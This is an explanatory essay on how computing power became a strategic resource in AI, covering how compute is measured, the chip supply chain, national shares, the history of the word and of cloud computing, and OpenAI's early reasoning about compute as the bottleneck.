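# Compute as a Strategic Commodity: How Computing Power Came to Dominate AI Industrial Policy

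## What is compute, how is it measured and who has it?

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for computing power as a quantity that firms and governments buy, hold and use, mainly to train and run AI models. Over about fifteen years it has gone from a line in IT budgets to a resource that governments ration, subsidise, trade and deny to rivals. Part of the reason is that compute comes from physical hardware that very few companies know how to make, while people can easily copy and share the data and algorithms that AI development also needs (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

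### Chips and data centres

An ordinary processor works through a varied list of instructions, each as quickly as possible. An AI chip, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU), applies one instruction to many numbers at once. Teaching notes from the University of Illinois compare it to a kitchen where someone calls out each step and all the cooks carry it out together, each with different ingredients. This design suits neural networks because running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and most of those calculations do not depend on each other. Much other software runs poorly on a GPU, and everyday apps would feel very slow, because a GPU completes a lot of work over time but is slow to finish any single instruction.

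Large models need thousands of these chips working as one machine. Fast memory inside each chip's package supplies it with data. The data centre adds ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power equipment and a network that carries intermediate results between the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the AI industry, estimates that an AI data centre's total power draw is roughly twice the rated draw of its chips.

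Electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's costs, though getting connected to it can be difficult. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In the United States, electricity came to less than 5% of annual revenue under their baseline assumptions. Doubling the electricity price would cost the site $441 million over its life, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million.

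### Training and inference

Training builds a model from data. The chips compute the model's output on a piece of text, measure how far off it is, adjust the numbers that make up the model (its parameters) and repeat this process for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of data (a word or part of a word), and inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. The same amount of compute would let the finished model process about 50 trillion tokens. The developer pays for a training run once, but pays more for inference as the number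 of users grows.

The line between training and inference has blurred. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in *Compute is a Strategic Resource* that AI companies also need compute for research experiments, for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Much of that work consists of running a model in order to train one. When Epoch AI began estimating how the largest developers use their chips, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it made research a separate category.

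### Four units and what they leave out

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume the developer gets 40% of that speed. Assume also that each chip rents for $2.50 per hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads.

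| Unit | Size of the run | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | about 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.4 × 2.592 million seconds |
| GPU-hours | 7.2 million | 10,000 chips × 720 hours |
| Dollars | $18 million | 7.2 million GPU-hours × $2.50 |
| Megawatts | 14 | 10,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts |

FLOP come closest to measuring the work itself, so researchers use them to compare training runs. But operations differ in precision, the number of digits a chip uses in its arithmetic. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, yet the database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts low-precision and high-precision operations the same. FLOP also don't measure how fast data moves between memory and chips, which matters a great deal for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that accounts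 for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while the ordinary measure of compute grew 2.6-fold.

GPU-hours are easy to meter and bill, but they don't account for differences between GPUs. According to Epoch AI, the H100 cost six times as much as the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016, and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. An hour on an H100 therefore provides about as much computation as a hundred hours on a P100. A GPU-hour also costs the same whether the chip is computing or idle.

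The dollar value of compute depends on the date and the contract. The $2.50 here is only an illustration, and newer chips earn more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site full of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, earns nearly $200 million a month. If each chip accounts for about 2 kilowatts, that is roughly $5.50 per chip per hour. Owning chips is also very different from renting them. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the 10,000 chips in the example would cost $340 million, before servers, network and building.

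Megawatts measure the rate of energy use: 14 megawatts for 30 days comes to about 10 gigawatt-hours. Planners like the unit because the grid connection often limits what they can build. But megawatts don't show how much computing each watt delivers, which changes quickly. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much per watt as its A100 of 2020. The 1.4 kilowatts in the example is twice the H100's rating of 700 watts. Current chips draw around 1,000 watts each, so at the same ratio, the same number of them would need closer to 20 megawatts.

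To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", usually by comparing top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI cautions that chips with the same top speed can have different strengths. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year.

### From the lithography machine to the cloud

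Nearly every step of the AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. The chain begins with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all of them.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures most AI chips. IAPS puts its share of leading-edge logic chip production at about 90%, and Epoch AI says nearly all of the global supply of AI chips passes through the company. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, though it is building in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip, and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor. AI chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers, which in late 2025 were perhaps the memory makers.

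AI chip companies mostly design their chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Nvidia is by far the largest, but its share depends on what one counts. IAPS put its share of the AI chip market at 80–95% in 2025. Epoch AI credits it with about half of the AI chips shipped by the end of that year and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Much of the gap probably comes from Google, which has mainly rented out its own chips, called TPUs, instead of selling them, so a count of chip sales misses most of them. Google's position is also getting stronger. Broadcom, which helps to design and supply TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei have smaller shares, with Huawei at roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

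Epoch AI estimates that the cloud companies at the end of the chain (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and its own TPUs make up three-quarters of that.

Most of the companies that build the leading models rent their chips rather than own them. OpenAI has rented from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than these companies.

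### How countries compare

The most quoted figures on national shares of AI computing power come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which put the United States at about 75% and China at about 15% in March 2025. The study uses a dataset that Epoch AI maintains. The researchers listed every large AI cluster they could identify, estimated each one's performance from its chips, and added up the results by the country where the cluster is located.

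That method misses many clusters because they are not public. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. It shows China's share rising from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 and then falling, but the researchers were unsure whether the rise was real or an artefact of thin coverage. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure. Location can also mislead, because a cluster may belong to a foreign company and a customer on another continent may be renting it.

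In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of where AI chips end up that doesn't depend on finding the clusters. The method, described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, combines customs records with data on China's domestic production. It can work because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most cross a border on the way to their users. By this estimate, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at less than 5% in 2025.

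The two estimates do not show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%, since one counts known clusters at a single date and the other counts several years of deliveries. There is better evidence that the American share is rising. A Taiwanese news report on the October estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives the United States 78% of the compute delivered in the first half of 2026. The same report puts China at about 18% by number of chips. The 10% figure is lower because China relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. Measured in gigawatts, China's share is around 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's data on chip ownership.

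Customs records are incomplete too, because they can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. One sign of this smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The United States would still lead if the estimates were off by this much, but China's share is not known to within a few percentage points.

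The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its AI compute, because most data centres do little AI work. Stanford HAI finds 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 giant sites, some still under construction, represent about 27% of the world's AI compute.

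### Commodity, strategic resource, industrial policy

In markets, a commodity is a good whose units are interchangeable regardless of supplier, such as wheat of a given grade. People also use the word more loosely for any valuable raw input. Those who call compute a "strategic commodity" usually mean the looser sense, which does not require units of compute to be interchangeable.

A strategic resource is an input that a state thinks too important to its security or economy to leave wholly to the market. A good can be both a strategic resource and a commodity in the strict sense, as oil is. IAPS argues that compute is a strategic resource because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful both economically and militarily. The market shares above support the claim that it is concentrated. The smuggling estimates show that control is possible but incomplete. One sign of scarcity is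 that buyers cannot get all the chips they want, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) concluded that chip production had become a binding constraint on how fast anyone could add compute. IAPS points instead to the price of a flagship Nvidia GPU, which is three times what it was five years earlier. That is weak evidence, since each new chip also does far more work and the price of a given amount of computation has kept falling.

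Industrial policy is government action to build up or steer particular industries through subsidy, procurement, trade rules or planning. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, governments were already funding domestic chip production and subsidising access to compute for users outside the big technology companies. Export controls fit the definition less neatly because they are mainly meant to hold back a rival rather than build a domestic industry, but they still steer industries. After American rules restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, the company turned to a separate manufacturing chain for its AI chips.

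## How did "compute" become a noun for something firms buy?

The noun "compute" is centuries older than the electronic computer. English took it from the Latin *computus*, and *computer / compute* (2025), an article on the etymology site Wordorigins, dates it to about a century before the verb, which first appears in a poem of 1579. The noun first meant a treatise for working out the dates of church feasts, and later any reckoning. The World English Historical Dictionary's *Compute* quotes a writer who used the plural in 1588 and a bishop who in 1705 put some expenses at a hundred pounds "by a modest compute". After that the noun survived mainly in the phrase "past compute" or "beyond compute". Samuel Johnson used the first in 1776, and a scholar used the second in 1857. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Compute* (1913) marks the noun as rare. As late as 2012, the Collins dictionary's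 entry for *compute* gave calculation as the noun's only meaning.

The noun "compute" now means the capacity to calculate. Merriam-Webster's *compute* (2025) defines it as the power or resources that a computer or program needs to function. The dictionary includes the entry in its slang pages, though its editors call the word "more jargon than slang" and say it spread over the past decade through cloud computing and AI.

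The new sense probably grew out of engineering terms rather than "beyond compute". Operators of supercomputers call the machines that do the calculating "compute nodes", to distinguish them from those that store files or handle logins. Programmers call a job "compute-bound" when processor speed limits it. In phrases like these, "compute" could be a verb or a noun. Once people dropped the second word, "compute" became the name of a resource, alongside storage and networking.

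The noun was in use in AI writing by 2018, when OpenAI was already measuring the compute used in training runs. A year later the company wrote of spending billions of dollars on "large-scale cloud compute". Both examples come from a Guardian newsletter quoted in *compute ως ουσιαστικό*, a thread on a Greek language forum. The newsletter's writer still put the word in quotation marks and explained that it meant computing power. The Greek contributor said that dictionaries listed the noun only in "beyond compute" and that it would now have two meanings.

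### The computer utility

The idea of buying computing like electricity is much older than the modern noun "compute". In 1961, the computer scientist John McCarthy told an audience at MIT that computing might one day "be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system, with each subscriber paying only for the capacity they used (*The Cloud Imperative*, MIT Technology Review, 2011).

McCarthy was thinking of time-sharing. At the time, computers ran jobs in batches, and a programmer might wait hours for a result. A time-sharing computer switched between users' programs so quickly that each user seemed to have the whole machine. MIT first demonstrated time-sharing in November 1961. In his 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill explored where it could lead. According to History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive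 Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing*, he compared the computer utility to the electricity industry and described a supply that would expand with demand and seem infinite to the user.

For a few years this forecast looked sound. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* reports that about 800 service bureaus, firms that sold computer time and related services, took in $650 million in 1966 and were growing by 40% a year. General Electric believed it held 40% of the time-sharing market and expected that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as unusual as one with its own power plant.

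Telephone charges ruined the plan, because they made time-sharing unprofitable once a customer's terminal was more than about a hundred miles from the computer. In 1970 General Electric sold most of its computer business to Honeywell but kept the American and Canadian time-sharing division, which had never made a profit. Meanwhile, 91 new companies introduced smaller machines, called minicomputers, between 1968 and 1972. For the next thirty years most firms that wanted computing bought their own machines.

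### Carr's case against computing as strategy

Information technology grew from less than 5% of American companies' capital spending in 1965 to nearly 50% by the end of the 1990s, according to *IT Doesn't Matter* (Carr, 2003). In that *Harvard Business Review* article, Carr told executives to stop treating this spending as a source of advantage.

Nicholas Carr, then the magazine's editor-at-large, argued that a resource can give a firm a lasting edge only if it is scarce, because rivals can copy whatever they can easily buy. He distinguished proprietary technologies, such as a patented drug, from infrastructural ones, such as railways and electric power, which are worth far more when many firms share them. An infrastructural technology can favour a few firms at first, while access is still difficult. Around 1900, for example, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts put its factory near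 Niagara Falls to be close to an early hydroelectric plant. But as investors put in more money, capacity grows and prices fall, and soon every factory has electricity.

Carr thought computing had reached that last stage. The price of processing power had fallen from $480 per million instructions per second in 1978 to $4 in 1995. Data storage, processing and transmission had become "available and affordable to all", and companies already had more power than most of their work needed. He advised them to spend less, let others try new technology first, and worry more about breakdowns than about opportunities.

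The magazine published replies to Carr in June 2003. Several writers agreed that hardware was becoming a commodity but denied that it had ever been what gave firms an advantage. Vijay Gurbaxani, a professor of information systems, wrote that the scarce resource had always been managers who could create value with the technology. John Seely Brown, a former chief scientist at Xerox, and the consultant John Hagel made a similar argument. They added that railways and electricity had settled fairly quickly into standard designs, whereas computing kept producing new ones, so firms that were good at adapting could stay ahead.

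Paul Strassmann, a former chief information officer of Xerox and the US Defense Department, objected to Carr's reliance on analogy. Locomotives and turbines run into physical limits, and Strassmann saw no sign computing was nearing any. Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School thought it naive to rule out another break in the technology that would give firms new chances to gain an advantage.

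Tom Pisello, chief executive of the consulting firm Alinean, also challenged Carr's statistics. Carr had cited Alinean's finding that the 25 companies with the best returns spent 0.8% of revenue on information technology, against 3.7% for a typical company. Pisello replied that the worst performers spent just as little, so low spending didn't distinguish the best companies from the worst.

Carr replied that nothing in the letters contradicted him. If a firm does well because it organises its work better, he wrote, the advantage comes from the organisation, not the computers. That is a fair reply to Gurbaxani and to half of what Brown and Hagel wrote, but it doesn't address the possibility that computing might change enough to become scarce again.

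### Renting by the hour

Carr next argued, in a 2005 article later republished with a new preface (Carr, 2015), that companies would give up their data centres just as factories had given up their generators. In the United States, utilities' share of electricity production rose from 40% in 1907 to 80% in 1930. Like private generators, privately owned computers were wasteful because each firm had to buy enough capacity for its busiest moments. One study of six corporate data centres found that most of their 1,000 servers used only 10% to 35% of their processing power. Carr listed "Google and even Amazon.com" among the companies that might become the new utilities.

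Amazon launched its Elastic Compute Cloud the following year. "Cloud" came from engineers' diagrams, in which a cloud shape stood for whatever was happening elsewhere in the network. Two executives at the computer maker Compaq, George Favaloro and Sean O'Sullivan, were using "cloud computing" in late 1996, though it is uncertain which of them coined it, according to an article quoted in Zimmer's *cloud computing (1996)* (2013). But the phrase only caught on with Amazon's service (World Economic Forum, *Why do we call it ‘the cloud’?*, 2015).

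Amazon rented out virtual servers. Software divides a physical machine into several simulated ones that each behave like a separate computer. A customer can start one when needed and shut it down afterwards, which returns its capacity to a shared pool for other customers. The internet had meanwhile removed the long-distance telephone charges that had caused time-sharing to fail.

Rental changed how firms paid for computing. Buying a server is a capital expenditure. The firm pays upfront, records the machine as an asset and spreads its cost over several years. It also has to guess years ahead how much computing it will need, and if it guesses too high, it has paid for idle machines. Renting is an operating expenditure, with a bill that rises and falls with use, like the one for electricity.

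Whether it makes sense to rent or buy a chip depends on how much it will be used. At the H100 prices used earlier, renting at $2.50 an hour would take 13,600 hours, or about 19 months of continuous use, to add up to the chip's $34,000 price at release. A buyer who needed the chip for only one hour in ten would take more than 15 years to reach that point, and the chip would be obsolete long before then. An owner also pays for the server, electricity and staff, which pushes the break-even point back further.

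Those extra costs matter for ordinary computing too. In 2011, MIT Technology Review priced e-mail for a 50-person department. Buying a server with its software and licences cost at least $3,250, while Microsoft's cloud service cost $6,000 a year. The magazine still recommended the cloud, because the server price left out security updates, air conditioning and the person needed to run it.

The cloud company buys the machines, takes the risk that nobody rents them, and charges customers for doing both. By 2015 Amazon's cloud division was an $8 billion business with a 21% profit margin, and without it Amazon would have lost a lot of money in one quarter that year, according to Carr.

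Errata Security's *Cloud Computing is a Commodity, not a Utility* (2011) called Amazon's service the opposite of the utility McCarthy had imagined. McCarthy's subscribers would have shared one very large computer, whereas Amazon's customers each rent their own virtual machines from a stock of thousands. The technical difference is real, but Amazon's customers do pay only for the capacity they use, as McCarthy had imagined.

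Metering also gave people a reason to use "compute" as a noun. Cloud companies charge separately for processing and storage, so they need a name for each. Wiktionary's entry for *compute* labels the noun uncountable and chiefly a cloud computing term. It quotes a 2020 handbook on Microsoft's cloud, which explains that keeping compute apart from storage makes it easy to "pay for only what is consumed".

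### The premise that the AI boom removed

For some years, cloud computing seemed to confirm Carr's argument. A start-up could rent the same servers as a multinational by the hour, so access to them could hardly be an advantage.

Carr's rule about scarcity still held during the AI boom, but his premise that data processing was available and affordable to all no longer did. In October 2025 a source told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was "struggling to get enough compute for ChatGPT", a quotation Merriam-Webster now uses to illustrate the noun. The dictionary's main entry for *compute* includes press quotations about Oracle's 2025 agreement to sell OpenAI $300 billion of computing power over five years and, from *Fortune* in April 2026, speculation that Anthropic was short of computing resources and rationing them. In 2003 Carr had quoted Oracle's Larry Ellison as saying that most companies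 "spend too much" on information technology.

The Oracle contract also differs greatly from hourly rental. OpenAI committed to five years, at an average of $60 billion a year, well before the first delivery, due in 2027. It won't own the machines, but it has taken on much of the risk that an owner would bear.

Like Carr, his critics didn't foresee that a firm might know exactly what it wanted to do but be unable to get enough processors. Gurbaxani's claim that technology was never the scarce resource looks as dated as Carr's claim that technology had stopped being scarce. McFarlan and Nolan came closest, since they expected some new technology to upset the market, but they were thinking of firms that would spot a use for it before their rivals.

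The premise has failed only at the top of the market, however. A company can still rent all the computing it needs to run its payroll or its website. But AI developers found a use for computing that requires far more of it than the old business applications did, and their demand has outrun the supply of suitable chips.

Carr's theory can also explain the present shortage. He wrote that infrastructure can provide an advantage early in its construction, while physical limits or high costs restrict access, and AI data centres fit that description. According to his theory, the boom is a second build-out that will end as the railways' did, with too much capacity and no advantage for anyone. Brown and Hagel's objection is stronger here than it was in 2003. Railway track remained useful for decades, but each new generation of AI chips makes the last one a poor way to train a leading model, so there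 could be a glut of old chips and a shortage of new ones at the same time.

Carr's argument made a partial exception for countries. He accepted that a country's industries would "suffer heavily" if the country was slow to build a railway network or a power grid, even though no single firm gains an edge from a grid that all firms share. So a government could agree with his whole article and still worry about falling behind in compute.

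### A noun without a plural

A firm in 1995 could count its computers, but "compute" is a mass noun, like "water", for something a firm has more or less of. One contributor to *Am I the only one annoyed at the term "compute"?*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, defended the word for this reason. The contributor wrote that engineers set up and named individual machines before the cloud. Afterwards, capacity was "just a dial you could turn", and they needed a word for a continuous quantity.

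Because "compute" is an uncountable noun, people can also use it to add up things that have no common unit. A company needs chips, buildings, grid connections and loans to do large-scale computing, and an executive can say that a deal "adds compute" whether it buys processors, leases a site or secures electricity. In the same discussion, another contributor explained that compute simply meant hardware, such as the chips Amazon buys from Nvidia, while the first had used the word for rented capacity.

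Perry (2026) objects to the noun in *“Compute” Is a Jargonistic Scourge. Ban It!* He asks what an executive who claims to have "more compute" actually has. His possible answers include chips, energy, data centres, capital expenditure, cloud access, GPU-hours, engineering talent and time. He thinks the word widens meaning, when good technical language narrows it. He suspects that people like it partly because it marks them as insiders. He also thinks it makes huge, electricity-hungry buildings owned by very rich companies sound like a natural substance, "something mined from the earth".

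Perry is right that the word "compute" can hide a disagreement. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as many calculations per watt as its A100. A company with 20 megawatts of A100s therefore has twice the compute of a company with 10 megawatts of B200s when measured by power, but a third less when measured by calculations. Each could truthfully claim to have more. A government that promises to double its compute commits to very little unless it names a unit.

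The complaint that physical things disappear from view is older than the noun "compute". The SIGCIS computing historians' post *Frictions in the Cloud* recounts that when Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud broke down, the historian Paul Ceruzzi pointed out that the cloud consisted of real data centres in real places. "Cloud" is more misleading than "compute", which at least suggests that something is doing arithmetic.

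Perry's complaint that the industry turned a verb into a noun is weaker, because the noun came first. The replacements he suggests don't solve the problem either. "Computing power" is also uncountable and doesn't specify a unit. When CNBC reported that Oracle had sold "$300 billion worth of computing power", readers couldn't tell how many chips or megawatts that meant. The Chinese counterpart, *suanli*, literally means calculating power and is just as flexible. "Servers" and "machines" are more concrete, but a cloud customer often doesn't know which machines it is using, and a researcher comparing training runs on different chips wants to know the amount of calculation, regardless of the hardware.

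For those purposes, "compute" is useful shorthand if it comes with a unit, as in a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The word is most misleading in speeches and budgets, where it often appears without a number or with only a sum of money. Regulators have less room to be vague, and the US derivatives regulator now uses the word too.

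## Why did AI researchers decide that compute was the bottleneck?

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest for programs that label photographs. The network, later called AlexNet, suggested five labels for each photograph and missed the right one 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers had trained it for five or six days on two GTX 580s, Nvidia graphics cards sold for playing video games.

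Neural networks had existed for decades, but in the 2012 ImageNet contest one worked surprisingly well when given enough computation and data. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which described the winning network, said that its size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long the researchers were willing to train it. The paper predicted better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The contest couldn't show whether computation or data mattered more.

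### A 300,000-fold rise

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and three years later the company tried to measure how much more compute researchers were using. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) charts 15 systems. The first is AlexNet, and the last are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which the Google-owned lab DeepMind built to play board games. The systems in between include image classifiers, speech and translation systems, and OpenAI's own bot for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI chose systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate how much they used.

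OpenAI counted training operations directly where it could, multiplying the operations needed for one example by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. For other systems, it multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of that speed. The two methods agree closely for AlexNet, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the increase it found.

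AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Across all the systems OpenAI examined, the trend was for compute to double every 3.4 months. Under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, it would have doubled about every two years and risen only sevenfold. Better chips explained part of the difference, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. When OpenAI added older systems going back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012.

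AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the first version, which had slightly different numbers, with compute doubling every 3.5 months against 18 months for Moore's law. The choice of systems matters more than that correction, because fifteen famous results are not a random sample, and the two at the top of the chart were far ahead of everything else at the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

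Later estimates of the growth rate are lower. An estimate based on more systems and data up to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. Epoch AI (2026) puts it at 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020, or fivefold growth each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same yearly rate. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's total. If the 2018 trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

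The 2018 analysis also couldn't show how much of the period's rapid progress came from rising compute, whichever systems it included. OpenAI named three drivers of progress (algorithms, data and compute) and tracked compute because it was the easiest to measure. OpenAI itself listed important results that had needed very little compute, including the transformer, which was introduced in a 2017 paper and is now the design behind nearly all language models. Training the paper's model took about 15 times as much compute as training AlexNet, and roughly one twenty-thousandth as much as training AlphaGo Zero.

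### OpenAI's estimate and its change of structure

OpenAI had already settled the argument about compute in private. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published emails between its founders as part of its legal fight with Musk, who co-founded it as a non-profit and was its biggest early donor. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He wrote that large clusters of chips were well worth having but "play a less important role" than talented people.

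By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind because researchers had learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on a single experiment. A big cluster could now run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Previously, a large cluster had let a lab run many experiments at once, which he thought was of little use, so a university could compete with Google. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and reckoned that a competitive lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI's Dota 2 project was already using more than a thousand processor cores for each experiment on the simplest version of the game. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to make sure "compute power is not a constraint".

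Sutskever set out a fuller theory in July. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose their train of thought if they wait longer for a result. Hardware speed therefore limited what anyone could discover. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. He guessed that Google's main AI lab had around 100,000. Spending would then have to rise exponentially each year, though he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all areas.

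The $10 billion in Sutskever's email was a guess, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle now commits it to an average of $60 billion a year. In the same email, he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also listed several ideas that researchers still needed besides compute, and wrote that OpenAI was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". But he had come to believe that, with enough hardware, researchers would find the right algorithms.

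Even the low estimate was far more than the non-profit could afford. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), another account from OpenAI, the non-profit raised a total of less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Fortune (2019) pointed out that it also competed with labs whose parent companies ran huge cloud businesses, so those labs didn't pay market rates for computing.

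In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed to set up a for-profit company, but the talks broke down in September over Musk's demand for control. Musk later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, saying it had decided to scale up much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). The non-profit's board kept control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI agreed to use its Azure cloud (Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*). In October, chief executive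 Sam Altman said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Fortune, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*).

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the non-profit and enriched themselves. At the trial in spring 2026, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Sutskever told the jury that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", and dated the founders' discussion of a for-profit to the Dota 2 victory of August 2017, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*

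OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and its leaders had an interest in blaming the cost of compute. But Sutskever wrote his emails years before anyone sued, and Musk agreed with him about the cost in his own messages. The evidence on motive is more mixed. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. That November, Brockman wrote in his journal that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars*). The jury did not settle the question, because it found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

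The need for compute explains why OpenAI went looking for investors, but not how much of the company the founders and investors should own.

### The bitter lesson

Two days after OpenAI announced its new structure, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that is the best-known statement of the belief in compute. Sutton (2019) wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective."

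Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation. The amount available hardly changes over the few years of a research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This is satisfying and works at first, but it makes the program more complicated and harder to improve with extra computation, so progress levels off. Eventually, as computation gets cheaper, someone overtakes the hand-built program with a simpler method that can use much more computation. Sutton thought two kinds of method could keep improving with more computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

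He gave four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks then beat the statistical methods. In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

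Sutton's examples are good, but he picked them because they fit his argument. He didn't look for problems on which researchers had used a lot of computation and made no progress. His argument is also not a reason to buy compute quickly. If computation gets cheaper for everyone, a sensible researcher chooses methods that will benefit and waits. Only someone who wants results before the price falls has to outspend rivals, and by OpenAI's count researchers had been doing that since 2012.

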